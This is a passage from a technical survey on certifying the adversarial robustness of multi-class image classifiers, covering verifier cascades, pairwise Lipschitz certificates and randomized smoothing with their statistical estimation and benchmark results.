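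On the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, an attack succeeded on 12% of the images and the cascade certified the other 88%, which left no images for exhaustive search to decide. On the other network, the attack succeeded on 10% of the images and 2% remained undecided.

A cascade can also certify more than its strongest method. In another of Maleki and Adibi's tests, the linear method alone certified 14% of the images and the semidefinite method 22%, with no overlap. Together they certified 36% in less than half the semidefinite method's time. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge, so an "unknown" can result from the numerical solver as well as from the relaxation.

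Their cascade moves a whole image to the next method even if only one rival is unsettled. For one image of an "8", a loose semidefinite relaxation certified the margins over eight of the nine rivals. Its lower bound on the margin over "2" was −0.036, so it could not give a class-versus-all certificate. The full relaxation raised that bound to 0.179. Running it only for "2" would have taken one slow query instead of nine. CORE, described earlier, avoids the extra queries by trying several verifiers on each rival in turn.

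Many complete verifiers try a series of methods, ending with an exhaustive search. NNV, one of the tools in Kaulen and colleagues' report, first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis if the network is small enough.

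## How do Lipschitz certificates depend on the pair of classes?

A Lipschitz certificate divides each pairwise margin by the fastest rate at which that margin can shrink, and both the margin and the rate depend on the rival class. Many published certificates instead use a single rate for the whole network, which is still sound but can make the certified radius several times smaller. Once the rates are known, computing a certificate takes one forward pass, with no relaxation or search.

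### From rates to a radius

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves:

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

For a differentiable function with one output, the smallest valid Lipschitz constant L is the greatest length of its gradient (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Any larger constant is also valid, so a program that can only find an upper bound on the smallest one still gives sound certificates.

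Let $L_{cj}$ be a Lipschitz constant of the margin $m_j = s_c - s_j$. If the input moves by δ, the margin is still at least $m_j(x) - L_{cj}\|\delta\|$, which is positive as long as δ is shorter than $m_j(x)/L_{cj}$. Class c therefore beats every rival within the distance

$$r(x) = \min_{j\ne c} \frac{m_j(x)}{L_{cj}}.$$

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to certify robustness. Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 guarantee has the same form, but its rates hold only near the given input.

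The formula is exact for a linear classifier, as is the earlier ratio of margin to sensitivity. In other networks, a margin may shrink more slowly than its Lipschitz constant allows, and then r(x) underestimates the true distance.

### Two coarser constants

One shortcut is to find a Lipschitz constant for each class's score and add the two for the pair. The margin between c and j can't shrink faster than the greatest rate at which c's score can fall plus the greatest rate at which j's score can rise, so $L_{cj} \le L_c + L_j$. The two sides are equal only if both scores reach those rates in the same place and the same direction. The radius of 0.05 in the earlier one-versus-all example came from this sum.

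The other shortcut uses one constant L for the whole score vector, with $\|s(x)-s(x')\|_2 \le L\|x-x'\|_2$. The margin is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That second vector has length √2, so $L_{cj} \le \sqrt2\,L$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound is tight if the score vector can change at rate L while the score for c falls, the score for j rises by the same amount, and the other scores stay fixed.

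Because √2·L is the same for every rival, the runner-up always gives the smallest ratio of margin to constant, so the radius is the runner-up's margin divided by √2·L. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this form for its network, BRONet. Comparing c with the runner-up alone isn't sound in general, but it is here because the shared constant is large enough for the worst pair.

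The factor √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. If L is the Lipschitz constant with both inputs and scores measured in the ℓp norm, Brau and colleagues give the factor as $2^{1/q}$, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore the margin divided by 2L, as in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022).

Neither the whole-vector form nor the sum of class constants is always tighter. Suppose a network has two inputs and returns them as its two scores. Then L and both class constants are 1, and the margin's exact constant is √2. The whole-vector form gives √2, while the sum gives 2. But L also has to cover changes in the scores of classes outside the pair, so the sum can be tighter when those scores change quickly.

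### The four-class example

In the four-class example, the original input is x = 0, where A leads B, C and D by 0.5, 1.5 and 0.6. To the right of zero, C's score rises at rate 2 and the other three at rate 1. The scores change fastest there, so the whole-vector constant is √(1 + 1 + 4 + 1) = √7, or about 2.65. The class constants for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 2 and 1. A's margin over B never changes, so its constant is 0, and the margins over C and D each have constant 1.

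| Rival | Margin | Pairwise constant | Radius | Sum of class constants | Radius | √2 × √7 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0 | unlimited | 2 | 0.25 | 3.74 | 0.134 |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.74 | 0.401 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 3.74 | 0.160 |
| Smallest | | | **0.6** | | **0.25** | | **0.134** |

The true radius is 1.5, the distance at which C's score equals A's. B limits the radius from both shortcuts, even though its score can never exceed A's, because neither accounts for the two scores rising together. As with separate score ranges, most of the loss in radius comes from changes that the scores share. Subtracting h₁ from all four scores raises the sum-based radius to 0.6 and the whole-vector radius to 0.25, while the pairwise radius stays at 0.6.

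The rest of the gap, from 0.6 to 1.5, comes from D. A's lead over D stops shrinking before the two tie, but a certificate based on a constant rate is calculated as if the lead kept shrinking. A local constant wouldn't help, because the lead already shrinks at its full rate next to the original input.

### Bounds from the layers

We can read the exact constants off this example because it has only a few slopes. For a large network, the standard bound is the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

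To bound the Lipschitz constant of the margin between classes $c$ and $j$, a certifier replaces the last layer's matrix with the difference between two of its rows, $w_c - w_j$. The bound is the length of that difference times the product of the spectral norms of the earlier layers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses this bound. Merging the rows in the same way also tightens interval bounds.

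Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, changed network training to take advantage of the pairwise formula. In the networks they started from, every layer had Lipschitz constant 1, which required the last layer's rows to be orthogonal and have length 1. The difference between any two such rows has length √2, so the pairwise formula gives the same result as the whole-vector one.

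Singla and colleagues argue that keeping the last layer's rows at right angles hurts when there are many classes. Turning one row to improve one class forces all the others to turn, and with CIFAR-100 each row has 99 such constraints. They therefore dropped the right angles and certified each pair of classes using the difference between its two rows. They kept each row at length 1, which they call last-layer normalisation, because unconstrained rows tended to grow long during training, which shrank the radii. The difference between two rows then has length 1 if they are 60 degrees apart and length 2 if they are opposite.

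The ratio $m_j/\|w_c-w_j\|$ is the exact distance, measured in the values of the last hidden layer, from the image's position to the plane where c and j tie. With pairwise constants, any looseness in the certificate therefore comes from the layers before the last one.

On CIFAR-100 with a 15-layer network, last-layer normalisation raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 36/255 from 28.81% to 33.52%, and ordinary accuracy from 42.92% to 47.72%. Certified accuracy rose by at least 1.71 percentage points at each of the eight network depths tested. Singla and colleagues found no significant gain on CIFAR-10, which fits their explanation, since each row of the last layer's weight matrix has to be orthogonal to only nine others there. Normalisation affects both the training and the certificate, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

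### A class for "not certified"

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made the certificate part of the network. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, ⊥, which means that the prediction isn't certified. If c is the highest-scoring ordinary class, the score of ⊥ is

$$s_\bot(x) = \max_{j\ne c}\bigl(s_j(x) + \varepsilon L_{cj}\bigr).$$

The network answers c only if $s_c$ is above this value, which means every margin exceeds $\varepsilon L_{cj}$ and so r(x) exceeds ε. The main text of the paper uses the sum of two class constants in place of $L_{cj}$, and an appendix gives the tighter pairwise version. In the four-class example with ε = 0.5, A scores 2. ⊥ scores 2.5 with the sums, so the network rejects the input, but only 1.9 with the pairwise constants, so the network answers A with a certificate.

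Since the extra class ⊥ is never the correct label, an ordinary classification loss over K + 1 classes penalises uncertified predictions as well as wrong ones. The network therefore learns to keep its Lipschitz constants small relative to its margins. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) adapts the extra class to weaker guarantees, including affinity robustness, which allows some confusion between related classes.

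The guarantee also implies that the network gives the same class to any two inputs within 2ε of each other if neither gets the answer ⊥. Their midpoint is within ε of each input, so both certificates apply to it, and it can have only one class.

The constants are fixed after training, so certifying a new image takes little more computation than classifying it. Leino and colleagues' method, GloRo, certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. A method that computes local Lipschitz constants took 5.8 seconds, and the scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's method took 42 minutes. At ε = 36/255, GloRo had the highest certified accuracy of the three, at 58.4% compared with 51.3% and 50.9%.

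This result was unexpected, because a global constant has to bound the slope of the steepest part of the network, which may be nowhere near the image. Leino and colleagues proved that a global constant can certify as much as local constants if training can shape the function. In any finite set of inputs that local constants certify at ε, inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart. A function can assign every possible input to the class of the nearest input in the set, give that class a score equal to the distance to the nearest change of class, and set the other scores to zero. Every margin then has Lipschitz constant 1, and the global constant certifies the whole set at ε.

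With more than two classes, this argument requires pairwise constants. Each class score in the construction has Lipschitz constant 1, so adding the constants of two classes gives 2, which would certify only half the distance. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a function or that the function would classify new images well.

In practice, training closes much of the gap. The product of layer norms gave a global constant above ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 15.8 for the GloRo network, whose true constant was at least 11.0. The lower bound on the GloRo network's average local constant was 3.7, so local constants might still certify larger radii on many images.

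### Training on pairwise radii

Fazlyab and colleagues train directly on r(x). Their loss adds a penalty to cross-entropy for each correctly classified image, and the penalty falls as the certified radius grows. Since the minimum in r(x) responds to only one rival at a time, they replace it with a smooth version:

$$r_t(x) = -\frac1t \log \sum_{j\ne c} \exp\!\Bigl(-t\,\frac{m_j(x)}{L_{cj}}\Bigr).$$

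This never exceeds r(x) and is at most log(K − 1)/t below it. Every rival class affects training, and those with the smallest radii affect it most.

A loose constant would make this penalty push too hard against functions that are already robust, so Fazlyab and colleagues also developed a tighter bound, LipLT. For ReLU networks it starts from the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The first half is linear, so the program can multiply it out with the neighbouring layers, where positive and negative weights may cancel. Only the second half, which has constant 1/2, needs the product of norms. With one hidden layer with weights $W_0$, and $v = w_c - w_j$, the bound is

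$$L_{cj} \le \tfrac12\|vW_0\| + \tfrac12\|v\|\,\|W_0\|.$$

LipLT's bound is never looser than the product of norms, ‖v‖‖W₀‖, because ‖vW₀‖ ≤ ‖v‖‖W₀‖. In deeper networks, LipLT splits every ReLU layer in this way, so the number of norms to compute grows with the square of the number of layers, although a GPU can compute many of them in parallel.

In the four-class example, the hidden weights are (1, −1, 1), with norm √3. The row differences for C and D are (−1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), each with norm √2. The product of norms is √6, or about 2.45, for both rivals, although the exact Lipschitz constants are 1. Because $vW_0$ is zero for both, LipLT halves the bound to 1.22 and doubles the radius. The table gives the certified radius at x = 0 for each combination.

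| Constant for the pair | Exact values | LipLT | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| √2 × whole-vector constant | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.062 |
| Sum of two class constants | 0.25 | 0.158 | 0.107 |
| Pairwise constant | 0.6 | 0.490 | 0.245 |

Here the crudest way to bound a pairwise constant certifies more than the exact whole-vector constant does. Fazlyab and colleagues compared the three kinds of constant on their own trained networks, using LipLT for all of them and averaging over all pairs of classes:

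| Data set | Pairwise | Sum of two class constants | √2 × whole-vector constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.10 | 212.68 | 419.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.26 | 18.30 | 23.43 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.46 | 14.77 | 60.37 |

For the same margin, doubling the constant halves the radius. The whole-vector form is on average 6.5 times as large as the pairwise constant on MNIST, and about twice as large on CIFAR-10. Constants in different rows aren't comparable, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies its constants by ten without changing any radius. The comparison also favours pairwise constants somewhat, because the networks were trained specifically to keep them small relative to the margins. An average over pairs doesn't show how much the radius changes for a particular image, because that depends on the image's limiting rival.

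The effect on certified accuracy was mixed. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, Fazlyab and colleagues certified 64.16%, compared with 58.4% for a GloRo network with the same layer layout. On MNIST at radius 1.58, they certified 63.37%. Their table lists GloRo at 50.1%, but Leino and colleagues had reported 62.8% for a network with the same layout and a different activation function. On Tiny ImageNet, they certified 17.98%, below GloRo's 22.4%. Its 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, and Fazlyab and colleagues acknowledge that computing pairwise bounds can take too much computation for training when there are many classes or layers.

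### Networks built with constant one

Most of the best recent results come from 1-Lipschitz networks, whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. The product of the layer constants is then 1, but the margins are small if the layers shrink differences between inputs more than necessary. Designers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances. They often replace the ReLU, which erases differences between negative values, with functions such as MinMax, which sorts values in pairs.

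Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced it with training steps that move from one orthogonal matrix to another. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way for a network to combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift, possibly with a change of sign. These changes let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet on ImageNet.

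For N classes, Hu and colleagues take the smallest radius over N − 1 binary problems, one for each rival class. These are pairwise margins in the sense used here, although they call the certificate "one-vs-rest". The table gives their results in Euclidean distance for models trained without extra data.

| Data set | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
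| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The LipNeXt networks in the table have 256 million parameters and the BRONet ones about 70 million, so size may explain part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters had slightly higher certified accuracy than the larger one at the two bigger distances, at 59.2% and 45.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger network's lower accuracy to overfitting on a small data set. Adding artificially generated training images improved the results considerably. With them, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters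 reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 87.2% and 78.3% for a network with BRONet's layers.

These distances are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A Euclidean distance of 36/255 changes each value by about two-thirds of an 8-bit brightness level if it is spread evenly across them, or changes one value by 36 levels if the rest stay fixed.

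On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network certified 41.2% of images at a distance of 36/255, with 57.0% ordinary accuracy. BRONet certified 40.7% with the help of generated images and 37.6% without them. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for a distance of 1. It certified 22.4% of images at that distance, compared with 14.2% for an older design, LiResNet. Its ordinary accuracy was only 41.0%, so many of the images it failed to certify were ones it misclassified.

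These certificates can't be applied directly to ordinary networks. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that the known global bounds for standard pretrained classifiers are too large to certify anything useful, so they use local estimates to reject suspicious inputs instead. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example they tested within the limit, with a formal guarantee for 62–82% of them. But at a distance of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, or 32.2% when the network was adversarially trained.

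### Corners

Even an exact pairwise Lipschitz constant can fail to certify a robust input of a piecewise linear network. Suppose class A's margin over a rival is the larger of −x₁ and −x₂, so the rival wins only where x₁ and x₂ are both positive. This margin has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. At (−0.9, −0.9) the margin is 0.9, so the certified radius is also 0.9. But the nearest point of the rival's region is its corner at (0, 0), which is 1.27 away, so the input is robust at ε = 1 even though the constant doesn't certify it.

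Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, shows that this is a general problem. The inputs exactly ε away from a corner of the decision boundary can form a curve around it. The inputs that a Lipschitz certificate only just certifies all have the same margin, and in a piecewise linear network such inputs form flat pieces, which can't match a curve exactly.

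Two networks can make the same predictions everywhere and still get different certificates. In the four-class example, D never has the highest score, so subtracting 1 from its score changes no prediction, but it raises the pairwise radius at x = 0 from 0.6 to the true value of 1.5. Leino therefore calls a certification method complete on a family of networks if, for every decision boundary the family can produce, at least one network with that boundary lets the method certify every robust input. By Leino's theorem, Lipschitz certification isn't complete on piecewise linear networks, because for some boundaries no such network exists, even if the method uses the exact Lipschitz constant. It is complete on the family of all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, because that family includes functions whose margin equals the distance to the boundary.

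Corners loosen the certificate more in high dimensions. Leino considers a corner where d flat faces meet at right angles, and the cube of side ε just outside it. The certificate fails on the whole cube, but only the inputs within ε of the corner are non-robust. These inputs make up 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. The farthest uncertified input in the cube is √d·ε from the corner, which is more than three times the required distance when d = 10. This is the worst case for a network with no spare capacity to round off the corner, and it doesn't show how often such corners occur near real images.

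A network can approximate the curve with many small flat pieces, but making the proof work this way takes capacity beyond what the network needs to classify robustly. Leino warns that the extra capacity may make it harder to stay robust on new images, and suggests smooth activation functions instead. Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with that warning but don't test it directly. Their larger CIFAR-10 network lost certified accuracy at the bigger distances until they added training data. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to LipNeXt, which isn't piecewise linear because its last step before classification takes a Euclidean norm over image positions.

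It also remains unclear how much 1-Lipschitz designs limit multi-class networks. Brau and colleagues report proofs that some of these designs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, such as the margin between two classes. They know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, such as the full list of class scores.

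## How does randomized smoothing handle more than two classes?

Randomized smoothing usually handles more than two classes by merging all classes except the predicted one and proving that the predicted class keeps more than half of the vote. The alternative is to compare the predicted class with the runner-up alone. When the vote shares are known exactly, this never gives a smaller radius than merging, and it can certify a class that has less than half of the vote. Merging is still more common because it requires only one statistical estimate.

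### The smoothed classifier

Smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that f is most likely to give:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = \mathbb{P}\bigl(f(x+\eta)=c\bigr), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The number $p_c(x)$ is the vote share of class c, and the proof uses only these shares. For g to be accurate, f has to classify noisy images well, so researchers usually train it on images with the same kind of noise. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image.

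### A radius from two vote shares

Let $p_A$ be the top class's share at x and $p_B$ the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that g returns the same class everywhere within the Euclidean distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84.

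The proof asks how many votes A could lose if the input moved by a vector δ of length d. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with the input. Points far behind the original input, in the direction opposite to δ, lose the largest fraction of their probability. A therefore loses most if f returns A exactly on the region behind some flat boundary at right angles to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, shows that no other arrangement with the same starting share is worse. A's share after the move is then

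$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\bigr).$$

By the same reasoning, a rival gains most when its votes lie on the side of a flat boundary that the input moves toward, and its share then rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. A stays ahead as long as its lowest possible share exceeds the rival's highest, which holds when d < R.

A single base classifier can produce both worst cases at once, because the two regions don't overlap when $p_A + p_B \le 1$. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about f than these two shares. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) obtains larger radii by also using a bound on how fast the base network's outputs change. The paper only estimates that bound in its experiments, so these larger radii are not certificates.

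Each rival class j has its own pairwise radius, found by replacing $p_B$ with $p_j$ in the formula for R. These radii are Lipschitz certificates. The transformed share $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for every class c, so each radius is a pairwise margin divided by the sum of two class constants, 2/σ. Because this divisor is the same for every rival, the runner-up, which has the smallest margin, always has the smallest radius, R.

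In the four-class example from the earlier sections, the network returns A for x between −1.5 and 1.5, and C elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 1, A's vote share is 86.6% and C's is 13.4%, which gives a radius of 1.11. With σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.39. B and D never win a vote, so their small margins don't affect the radius. Both radii are for the smoothed classifier, and they are well above the 0.6 that exact pairwise Lipschitz constants gave for the network itself.

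The certified radius can still be far smaller than the true one. Suppose f returns class 1 everywhere except between −0.61 and 0.61, and σ = 1. Class 1 has its lowest share, about 54%, at x = 0, so the smoothed classifier returns it for every input. The certified radius at zero is only about 0.1, because some other base classifiers with the same 54% share there produce smoothed classifiers whose answer changes just beyond that distance.

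### Merging the rivals

Cohen and colleagues' program, CERTIFY, doesn't estimate the runner-up's share. The rivals together have the share 1 − $p_A$, so no single one can have more, and CERTIFY uses this value for $p_B$. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius becomes

$$R_{\text{rest}} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This treats all the rivals as one class. If $p_A$ is at most one half, CERTIFY abstains.

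Suppose A has 80% of the vote and the runner-up has 5%. The radius against the merged rivals is 0.84σ, while the two-class radius is (0.84 + 1.64)σ/2 = 1.24σ, which is nearly 50% larger. At a distance of 0.84σ, A's share may fall to 50%, but the runner-up's can't rise above about 21%. The merged radius is smaller because it guarantees that A keeps a majority, and A can win with less than that.

Now suppose A has 45%, the runner-up has 15%, and smaller classes share the remaining 40%. The merged form certifies no radius, although A has at least three times as many votes as any other class. The two-class radius is (−0.13 + 1.04)σ/2 = 0.46σ.

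The difference shrinks as A's share approaches 100%. In this table, the runner-up always has half of the votes that A doesn't get.

| A's share | Runner-up's share | Radius against merged rivals | Two-class radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.25σ | 0.55σ |
| 80% | 10% | 0.84σ | 1.06σ |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.33σ | 2.45σ |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 3.09σ | 3.19σ |

Merging the rival classes gives the same certified radius as the two-class form if a single rival gets all the remaining votes. Cohen and colleagues report that this is roughly what happens in practice, which is one reason they considered merging acceptable. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) found a larger difference on CIFAR-10 with strong noise (σ = 1). The average certified radius, a summary measure that some researchers criticize, was 0.50 with merged rivals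 and 0.61 with the two-class form.

Merging is still the usual choice. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes it as a standard simplification, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses it in its experiments.

### Estimating the shares

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so CERTIFY estimates them from random samples. It first classifies 100 noisy copies of the image and picks the most frequent class. It then classifies 100,000 new copies and counts the votes for that class. From this count it computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on $p_A$, which exceeds the true share with probability at most α, usually 0.001. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY puts it into the radius formula. The second batch has to be separate because the chosen class's share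 of the first batch tends to be higher than its true share.

Sampling limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n votes go to A, the true share could be slightly below 100%, so its lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With α = 0.001, a unanimous vote certifies 2.46σ from 1,000 samples, 3.20σ from 10,000 and 3.81σ from 100,000. Plots of certified accuracy therefore fall abruptly to zero at the maximum certifiable radius, even if the smoothed classifier is robust far beyond it. In the four-class example, reducing σ to 0.25 would raise the radius computed from exact shares to 1.47, but 100,000 samples could certify at most 0.95.

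Voráček raises the bound slightly by adding a random number to the Clopper–Pearson calculation. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the ordinary bound is usually lower than an error rate of α requires. The randomized version has an error rate of exactly α, and the gain is largest for vote shares near 100%.

### Bounding the runner-up

The two-class radius requires a lower bound on $p_A$ and an upper bound on $p_B$ that hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. We can't be certain from the samples which class is the runner-up, so the upper bound must also account for that uncertainty.

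A Bonferroni correction, the cautious solution, bounds each class's share with an error probability of α/K, where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, that is one in a million per class. If all 10,000 samples vote for the same class, the correction certifies a radius of 2.99σ, compared with 3.20σ when the rival classes are merged. But if the observed shares are 80% and 5%, the correction certifies about 1.16σ, compared with 0.80σ for merged rivals. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of certificates, states the two-class radius with Goodman's simultaneous bounds instead.

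Voráček argues that two bounds are enough, each with part of the error budget α: a lower bound on $p_A$ and an upper bound on the share of the rival with the most observed votes. That rival may not be the true runner-up, but it received at least as many votes, so its upper bound is at least as high as the true runner-up's would be. The procedure can therefore fail only if the bound on $p_A$ or the bound for the true runner-up fails. With an even split of α, the unanimous vote above certifies a radius of 3.17σ, almost as much as with merged rivals. On CIFAR-10, how Voráček divided α between the bounds made no significant difference.

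Delattre and colleagues call an even split an error and give a counterexample. The argument does hold, however, if the top class is picked using a separate batch, as in CERTIFY. If the same votes are used to pick the top class and to bound its share, any class may come out on top by chance, so the bounds must allow for all of them.

Delattre and colleagues address this by grouping the classes. They use a first batch of 100 votes to identify the top class and the runner-up, and put all other classes in one bucket. If needed, they remove the bucket's largest classes one at a time until it has no more votes than the runner-up. They then use a second batch to bound the shares of the top class and each other group, dividing α by the number of groups. An upper bound on a group's total share also holds for every class in it. On ImageNet, this leaves three to five groups instead of 1,000 classes.

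In their tests with 10,000 samples per image, merging worked better than separate bounds for all classes when the noise was weak, and worse when it was strong. Grouping nearly matched the better method in both cases and beat both at intermediate noise levels. But grouping also uses a separate batch of samples to pick the top class, so Voráček's argument applies, and two bounds with α/2 each and no buckets would always give a radius at least as large as grouping does.

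Another option is to bound the difference between the top two shares directly instead of bounding each share. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, reports that this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 61.4% at a radius of 2.5. The results for larger radii are hard to believe. Certified accuracy stays at exactly 53.8% from radius 3.0 to 4.5, while the standard method certifies nothing from 3.0 on. That would require raising the largest radius that unanimous votes can certify by half, but a better estimate can raise it only slightly.

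### Votes that a filter discards

The two-class form is especially useful when a system discards some of its noisy copies, such as those the network classifies with low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes a system that discards nine copies out of ten. If A gets nine-tenths of the remaining votes, its share of all noisy copies is only 9%. The proof bounds the probability of a fixed event over all copies, so it does not justify using 0.9 in the radius formula, which would give 1.28σ. The fraction of copies that survive can also change as the input moves.

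The correct vote shares are fractions of all the copies, including the discarded ones. If a single rival gets all the surviving votes that don't go to A, then A's share is 9%, the rival's is 1%, and the two-class radius is 0.49σ. Counting the discarded copies as votes for the rivals would give no certified radius, because A's share is far less than half.

Khilji and colleagues tested this on the released image code of AuditVotes, a defence that filters votes by confidence. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, calculating certificates from the surviving votes gave 60.07% of images as correct and certified. A valid certificate for the same filtered classifier covered 32.02%, and ordinary smoothing without the filter covered 39.17%. Some of the claimed certificates were false. In a set of 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, the researchers found 12 whose prediction changed within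 the claimed radius, and confirmed each change with new samples.

The algorithm computes two upper bounds on the strongest rival's share and uses the smaller. The first comes from bounding each rival's share separately. The second is 1 minus a lower bound on the combined share of A and the discarded copies. Either bound can be the smaller one, because they divide the allowed error probability differently.

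### Averaging scores instead of votes

A vote records only which class scored highest on each noisy copy of the input. A program can instead average normalised scores, such as softmax probabilities, over the copies. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies the margin by which one class's average score exceeds another's. The method uses the distribution of the scores as well as their average, which gives significantly larger certified radii than the average alone. This pairwise certificate guarantees a chosen minimum margin, so it can cover a level of confidence as well as a label.

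*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) chooses the normalisation so that the scores vary less between noisy copies. This makes the estimates more precise for the same number of samples, which raises the certified radius, including for networks not trained for smoothing.

### What sampling costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image, using 100,000 samples per image on a 2018 graphics card. They tested only 500 ImageNet images. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 images in the standard ImageNet test collection would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A Lipschitz certificate, by comparison, takes one pass through the network.

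Many of those samples are unnecessary if the goal is only to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius r. When the rival classes are merged into one, the program only needs to test whether $p_A$ exceeds Φ(r/σ), which is about 0.69 for r = 0.5 and σ = 1. If $p_A$ is actually 0.95, a few hundred samples are enough. But the program can't repeat the usual test after every sample until it succeeds, because each repetition adds another chance of error.

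Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously at every sample size. One version uses an imaginary betting game for each possible value of the share. The game for the true value is fair, so a player who starts with one unit of money has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α units. The program rules out a value once the player's money in its game reaches 1/α units, and stops when all remaining values lie on the same side of the threshold.

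The table gives the average number of samples per image on CIFAR-10, compared with an earlier method that tries four fixed sample sizes in turn.

| Radius | Earlier adaptive method | Betting method | Earlier method, retrained network | Betting method, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

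The reduction ranges from 17% to 73%, depending on the radius and the network. Both methods use far fewer than 100,000 samples. The same approach works for the two-class form, with one sequence for the top class and another for the rival class with the most votes.

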